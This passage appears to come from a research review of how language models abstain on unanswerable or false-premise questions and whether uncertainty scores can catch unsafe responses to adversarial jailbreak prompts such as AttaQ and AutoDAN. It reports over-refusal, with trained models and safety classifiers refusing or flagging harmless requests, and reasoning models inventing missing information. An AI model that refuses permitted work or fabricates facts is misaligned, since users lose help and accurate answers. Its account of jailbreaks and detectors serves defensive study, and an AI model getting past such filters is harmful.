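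Wagner also checked whether Llama-3.1-8B would point out the false premise in its answer. Under a standard prompt, the detector found no corrections for any of the 120 false premises, although it looked only for explicit wording and could have missed subtle ones. When Wagner told the model to point out any false assumption, it contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. One answer wrongly stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

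Wagner did not count hedge words, so any conclusion about InDU is an inference. A model can hedge without contesting a false premise, so hedge counts might still help identify these questions. But if the model doesn't notice that a premise is false, it has no obvious reason to hedge more than usual. InDU would then do much worse on questions like the one about Einstein's iPhone than on SelfAware, and possibly no better than chance.

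The hidden-state probe reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model writes an answer. Its near-perfect result on SelfAware depends heavily on vocabulary, but its result on CREPE is well above what the words alone can explain. A simpler version, which uses the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, reached 0.74 to 0.78. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the model's activations seem to contain some signal of answerability that is common to both datasets.

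The probe also made the instruction to challenge premises more useful. Wagner gave that instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most doubtful. Llama then contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling precision, but with equal numbers of each kind of question, the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%.

Confidence helps detect wrong answers and the probe helps detect unanswerable questions, so Wagner combined them, showing an answer only if both scores passed their thresholds. For Llama on SelfAware, this kept 75% of the right answers, while a threshold on confidence alone kept 31% under the same limits on errors. But the test set contained only 16 right answers, so the combined method kept 12 and confidence alone kept 5. One of the limits was also lenient, allowing the system to show up to half of the wrong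 answers.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of unanswerable questions. Two of the four researchers, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, also worked on the 2024 study. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in total, and sorts them into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It leaves out SelfAware because that dataset's questions span several scenarios and are not labelled by scenario.

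They used a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each response abstained, instead of counting hedge words. The judge can recognise a request for clarification or a corrected premise, neither of which needs a hedge word. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. One flaw is that its prompt includes the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. If the judge is biased towards that label, it will overstate every model's performance.

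The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, 0.71. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Llama 3.1 through the training stages of Tülu 3. The 70-billion-parameter version's average recall rose from 0.49 for the base model to 0.57 after training on example answers and 0.67 after direct preference optimisation. The 8-billion version's recall went from 0.44 to 0.43 and then 0.53. Preference training raised recall in both, much as RLHF improved hedge counting in Llama 2. But the training data included part of one of the benchmark's datasets, which may have inflated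 the gains. Training on example answers sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context.

The last stage of Tülu 3's training uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify. Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise that this stage made abstention worse, but average recall fell by only 0.01 in the larger model and 0.02 in the smaller one.

Training specifically for step-by-step reasoning lowered recall far more. Recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.46 for a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. The reported average drop of 24% is the mean of these two differences in percentage points. The relative drops are 30% and 39%. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

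### Results on later models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk* (2026) and the site's companion pages for UMWP, QAQA and FreshQA list recall for three later models on parts of the benchmark:

| Kind of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 95.7% | 100% | 82.6% |
| Unanswerable maths problem | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
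| Questionable premise | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Answer recently changed | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |

Results still vary widely between scenarios. The percentages suggest small samples, perhaps 20 to 60 unanswerable questions per scenario, so small differences between models mean little. The last row is also hard to interpret. AbstentionBench counts these questions as unanswerable because their answers changed in late 2024, after the original models' training data ended, but a newer model's training data may include the new answers.

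Reasoning still seems to make abstention worse in many settings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, and all of them abstained less reliably than human volunteers. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. A training reward that penalised the extra reasoning raised abstention performance by an average of 14.7%. On the robot tasks in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings.

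Questions with false premises may be an exception. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests questions that assume a false claim with varying degrees of conviction. At the highest degree of conviction, turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B from 36.5% to 55.2%. Reasoning lets a model check a claim against what it learned in training, but this doesn't help when the question lacks necessary information.

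The most recent results suggest that models differ more in how readily they abstain overall than in how well they recognise when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra when the right answer was among the options. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

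Even these tests may be easier than real use. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), ten models correctly abstained on 57.4% of unanswerable questions asked on their own, but on only 50.9% when a short scenario came first. SelfAware's questions have no such scenario.

### Whether hedges reflect internal confidence

InDU depends on models hedging when they are uncertain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how decisively GPT and Gemini models of that period stated an answer with how often 20 further samples contradicted it. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 and did not hedge at all. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged on consistent answers and sounded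 certain on inconsistent ones.

These were short factual questions, which may be why the models hedged less than Llama 2 did on SelfAware. Llama 2's hedging did not follow its probabilities either. It used more than twice as many hedge words on unanswerable questions as on questions it answered wrongly, although its entropy was slightly lower on the unanswerable ones. It may have learned to hedge on certain kinds of question, which can help detect them even if the hedging does not reflect the model's own uncertainty.

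Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They trained a small model on human ratings to convert a hedged sentence into a confidence score, so that "almost certain" and "I guess" count differently. With GPT-5-mini, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.57 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.67 when the prompt asked for hedging. A score based on the meanings of several sampled answers reached 0.81, so hedges took less computation but were less informative. On the harder SimpleQA, prompted hedging did better than sampling, with 0.81 against 0.73. Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence, which may have helped the hedging score there.

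Even if models use hedges differently from people, each phrase could still have a stable meaning for a given model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 11 datasets. They asked the models to hedge when uncertain and measured how consistent the sampled answers were when each phrase appeared. Most phrases corresponded to similar levels of confidence, and those levels shifted from one dataset to another.

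The order of the phrases had a correlation of 0.88 between datasets for Qwen3-32B, but this fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge. Most of the apparent stability therefore came from the difference between sentences with and without a hedge. For an abstention system, this suggests that checking whether an answer contains any hedge may be about as informative as counting the hedge words or weighting them individually.

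## Withholding unsafe answers

In their third experiment, Tomani and colleagues gave models adversarial prompts, designed to get past a model's safety training, and measured whether the uncertainty scores could identify the unsafe responses. They compared three 7-billion-parameter models: the Llama 2 base model, the RLHF model, and Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 that other developers trained on about 125,000 shared chatbot conversations, without reinforcement learning. The prompts came from AttaQ and AutoDAN, which they chose because few other prompt collections had drawn many unsafe responses from Llama 2.

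The last four columns give the AUROC for separating unsafe responses from safe ones:

| Prompts | Model | Safe response rate | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | InDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | Base | 7.4% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| AttaQ | Vicuna | 54.1% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| AttaQ | RLHF | 92.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| AutoDAN | Base | 9.0% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
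| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 11.5% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| AutoDAN | RLHF | 92.5% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The statistical scores worked well on both collections only for the RLHF model. On AutoDAN, its negative log-likelihood was almost always higher for unsafe responses than for safe ones. For the other two models, the scores did little better than chance, apart from a modest signal for Vicuna on AutoDAN. The base model's semantic entropy scored 0.24 on AutoDAN, a fairly strong signal in the wrong direction, so a threshold on it would generally withhold a larger share of safe responses than of unsafe ones.

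### What "70% up to 99%" means

The abstract says that abstention can "increase safety by 70% up to 99%". The RLHF model's safe response rate was already above 92%, so it had no room for an increase of that size. The percentages are the shares of unsafe responses that a threshold on negative log-likelihood filtered out. On AttaQ it filtered 70% at the cost of 30% false abstention, and on AutoDAN 99% at the cost of 10%. (An appendix describes the AutoDAN result more favourably, as almost 100% with almost no false abstention.)

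Tomani and colleagues also tried withholding only the most uncertain 10% of responses. The safe response rate rose from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ and from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN. For 1,000 prompts, the two settings work out roughly as follows:

| | AttaQ | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses before abstention | 79 | 75 |
| Withholding the most uncertain 10%: unsafe responses removed | 35 | 70 |
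| Withholding the most uncertain 10%: safe responses removed | 65 | 30 |
| Headline threshold: unsafe responses removed | 55 | 74 |
| Headline threshold: safe responses removed | 276 | 93 |

On AutoDAN, the setting that withholds fewer safe responses removes nearly all the unsafe ones. On AttaQ, it leaves 44 unsafe responses, and removing 20 of those means withholding about 211 more safe responses.

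Withholding safe responses did less harm in this experiment than it might appear, because those responses were refusals. A user who gets a message that the system can't answer instead of "I can't help with that" loses almost nothing. A safety filter does more harm when it withholds answers to ordinary questions, such as requests for recipes or travel tips. Every prompt in the experiment was adversarial, so the false abstention rates of 10% and 30% don't measure how often that would happen.

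### Refusals and awareness of danger

Tomani and colleagues labelled a response as safe if it contained keywords typical of refusals, and as unsafe otherwise. A filter that showed only responses with these keywords would therefore score a perfect AUROC of 1, although it would be useless in a real chatbot. The experiment included no harmless prompts, so its results can't distinguish a good safety filter from this one.

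The design therefore leaves open what negative log-likelihood was measuring. Stock refusals score low because their wording is predictable and because they are usually short, which matters when the score is a sum over tokens. Tomani and colleagues did not control for length. The low scores may reflect stock wording and brevity more than any information about danger.

Tomani and colleagues conclude that RLHF "notably enhances" a model's "uncertainty awareness" about safety, and their results offer some support. Vicuna refused about half of the AttaQ prompts, yet its uncertainty scores were no better than chance at identifying unsafe answers, so refusals alone don't make uncertainty a signal of safety. Compared with Vicuna, the RLHF model must have been more certain when it refused, less certain when it complied, or both.

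Newer models show a similar difference even when the score corrects for length. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the average entropy per token in responses to 1,000 adversarial prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.48 in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. Three other Llama and Qwen models also had higher entropy in harmful responses. The gaps were between 0.58 and 1.02 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.66 to 0.76 if the scores followed a bell curve. That range is close to the AttaQ result and well below the 0.99 on AutoDAN.

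Shen and colleagues describe this gap as evidence that models "know" when to refuse, but they attribute it to safety training. The training repeats a small set of refusal templates until the model produces them with high confidence, while harmful responses remain unfamiliar. When Shen and colleagues trained models to favour their most confident responses, the models resisted more adversarial prompts but also began to refuse some harmless questions.

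A more direct test of awareness is to ask a model whether it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that four leading models predicted their own refusals well overall, but their sensitivity fell by 40% to 75% for requests near the boundary between acceptable and harmful. Models therefore seem to have some usable information about their own limits, though it is weakest in the cases where a filter would be most useful. The result doesn't show that token probabilities contain the same information.

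### How much depends on the labels

Tomani and colleagues checked the keyword labels on AutoDAN against the majority vote of three human judges, and the two agreed on every response. This is good evidence that the labels were right for that collection. It also means the responses were safe exactly when they were refusals, so we can't tell from the AutoDAN results whether the score tracked safety or refusal. The study reports no such check for AttaQ.

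Tomani and colleagues also tried Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. It labeled every AutoDAN response safe, including the 7.5% that the judges considered unsafe. A paired t-test of this difference gave a p-value of 8.35 × 10⁻¹⁰, which implies a sample of about 480 responses. If so, the AUROC of 0.99 is based on only about 36 unsafe responses.

For AttaQ, they published the RLHF model's results under both sets of labels:

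| Score | AUROC with keyword labels | AUROC with Llama Guard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| InDU | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The choice of labels changes which scores appear to work. With Llama Guard's labels, semantic entropy falls to chance, and hedge counting, which looks unhelpful for safety in the main results, becomes an excellent detector. One possible reason is length, since negative log-likelihood and InDU both tend to rise with the length of the response and would do well if Llama Guard flagged mostly long responses. Llama Guard may also have flagged so few responses that a handful could change an AUROC substantially. Tomani and colleagues report neither the lengths nor the number flagged.

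Since Llama Guard missed every unsafe response on AutoDAN, its AttaQ labels are not obviously better than the keyword labels. But the keyword method can also mislabel harmless responses as unsafe, because a response can engage with a prompt and still be harmless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) avoids this by sorting responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The problem probably matters most for the base model, which may answer an adversarial prompt with harmless rambling. Labelling those responses unsafe would push the base model's AUROC towards 0.5.

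A model can refuse without showing any sign that it understood the danger, and even a correct refusal label reveals little about whether it did. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, judges separately whether a response refuses and whether it recognises the specific hazard, a distinction that a single safe-or-unsafe label would hide. Applying both judgements to Llama 2's responses could show whether its confident refusals also recognise the hazard.

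### Whether RLHF is the cause

The comparison of three models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Vicuna and the RLHF model come from different developers and differ in their training data, including how many examples of refusals it contains. The RLHF model was also trained on example answers before the reinforcement learning. Any training that teaches a model to refuse might have the same effect. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same safety examples and use reinforcement learning on only one.

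Results from other model families complicate the explanation further. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, scored only the first ten tokens of each response. Their score averages the negative log probabilities of the tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. They used 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 adversarial ones. The scores below are averages over the middle half of each group:

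| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Share of openly harmful prompts answered | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0% | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 62% | 0.59 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 86% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 94% | 0.81 |

The Llama 2 and Vicuna results agree with the 2024 study. Llama 2 was much less certain when it responded to adversarial prompts, and Vicuna was not. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weak safety training. But Mistral and the DeepSeek model also answered most of the openly harmful prompts, and their uncertainty still rose sharply on the adversarial ones, so strong refusal training doesn't seem necessary for this rise in uncertainty.

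The same three models were about as certain when answering openly harmful prompts as when answering harmless ones. This suggests that the score depends more on how strange adversarial prompts are than on how harmful the answer is. If so, a filter based on the score would let through any answer the model gave to a plainly worded harmful request. The evidence is inconclusive, because Rubenbauer and colleagues also used refusal keywords, which they say work poorly for Mistral and Vicuna. The DeepSeek model's scores on adversarial prompts were also nearly all identical, perhaps because it opened most of its responses with the same words.

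### The cost on harmless prompts

Length may have inflated the 2024 results, but Rubenbauer and colleagues' results for Llama 2 suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. All the scored texts had ten tokens, and the score still caught 94% of the adversarial prompts that the model had answered. Predictive entropy divided by length did equally well.

Their results also support the worry about stock refusals. Llama 2's refusals scored 0.01, while its answers to harmless prompts scored 0.14. A threshold chosen to separate refusals from unsafe answers, as on AttaQ and AutoDAN, could easily be lower than the scores of many ordinary answers.

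Rubenbauer and colleagues avoided this by setting the threshold from harmless prompts alone, at the 75th percentile of their scores, so the filter flags a quarter of harmless prompts by design. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are adversarial and the model answers them all. The filter would catch about nine of them but also flag about 248 harmless prompts, so fewer than 4% of the flagged prompts would be adversarial. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's classifier, almost never raised a false alarm on Llama 2's output but caught only 2% of the successful adversarial prompts, although it had only ten tokens of text to judge.

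Semantic entropy has a different problem when used to detect adversarial prompts. In an experiment described by Trehan and Chopra (2026) in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, it missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen models, and simpler measures of variation did better. Of these misses, 73% to 97% were attributed to consistent, templated refusals, which fits Liu's finding that tuning can make a model's sampled answers alike.

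These misses matter less for abstention than they appear to. If a model refuses a harmful prompt every time, there is no unsafe answer to withhold, and a low uncertainty score is the right result. The experiment counted those cases as failures because it was designed to flag prompts, while Tomani and colleagues wanted to flag responses. The experiment is also weaker evidence than a conventional study because AI agents did nearly all the design, coding and writing. The paper passed review by one human and three AI reviewers, who noted that it tested only one variant of semantic entropy.

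### Scores computed from the prompt

Some later detectors measure uncertainty while the model processes the prompt, without using its response. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) took activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and converted them into next-token predictions. They then computed the entropy of these predictions at each position in the prompt. The average entropy was an unreliable signal, but the direction in which entropy changed was more useful. The score that worked best for Llama 3.1 8B was the share of steps at which entropy fell.

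This score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama and 0.347 on Qwen, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the score captures how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful, and they present it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. They have not yet compared it with simple baselines such as the length or topic of the prompt. The Llama model was a base model, so safety training can't explain the original signal.

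Training a probe on the model's activations has produced better results. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) trained probes to predict an entropy score before the model writes anything. On 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.989 with Llama 3.2 3B, using about a hundredth of the computation of methods that sample several responses. But the entropy score already included information about safety, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty alone is enough to detect harmful prompts. As with SelfAware, a probe may also learn differences in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts. The obvious way to check is to test it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

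Dedicated safety classifiers, which don't use entropy, also have trouble with such prompts. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five classifiers, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from collections designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Recalibrating the thresholds changed this range to 11–23%, but the detection rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.
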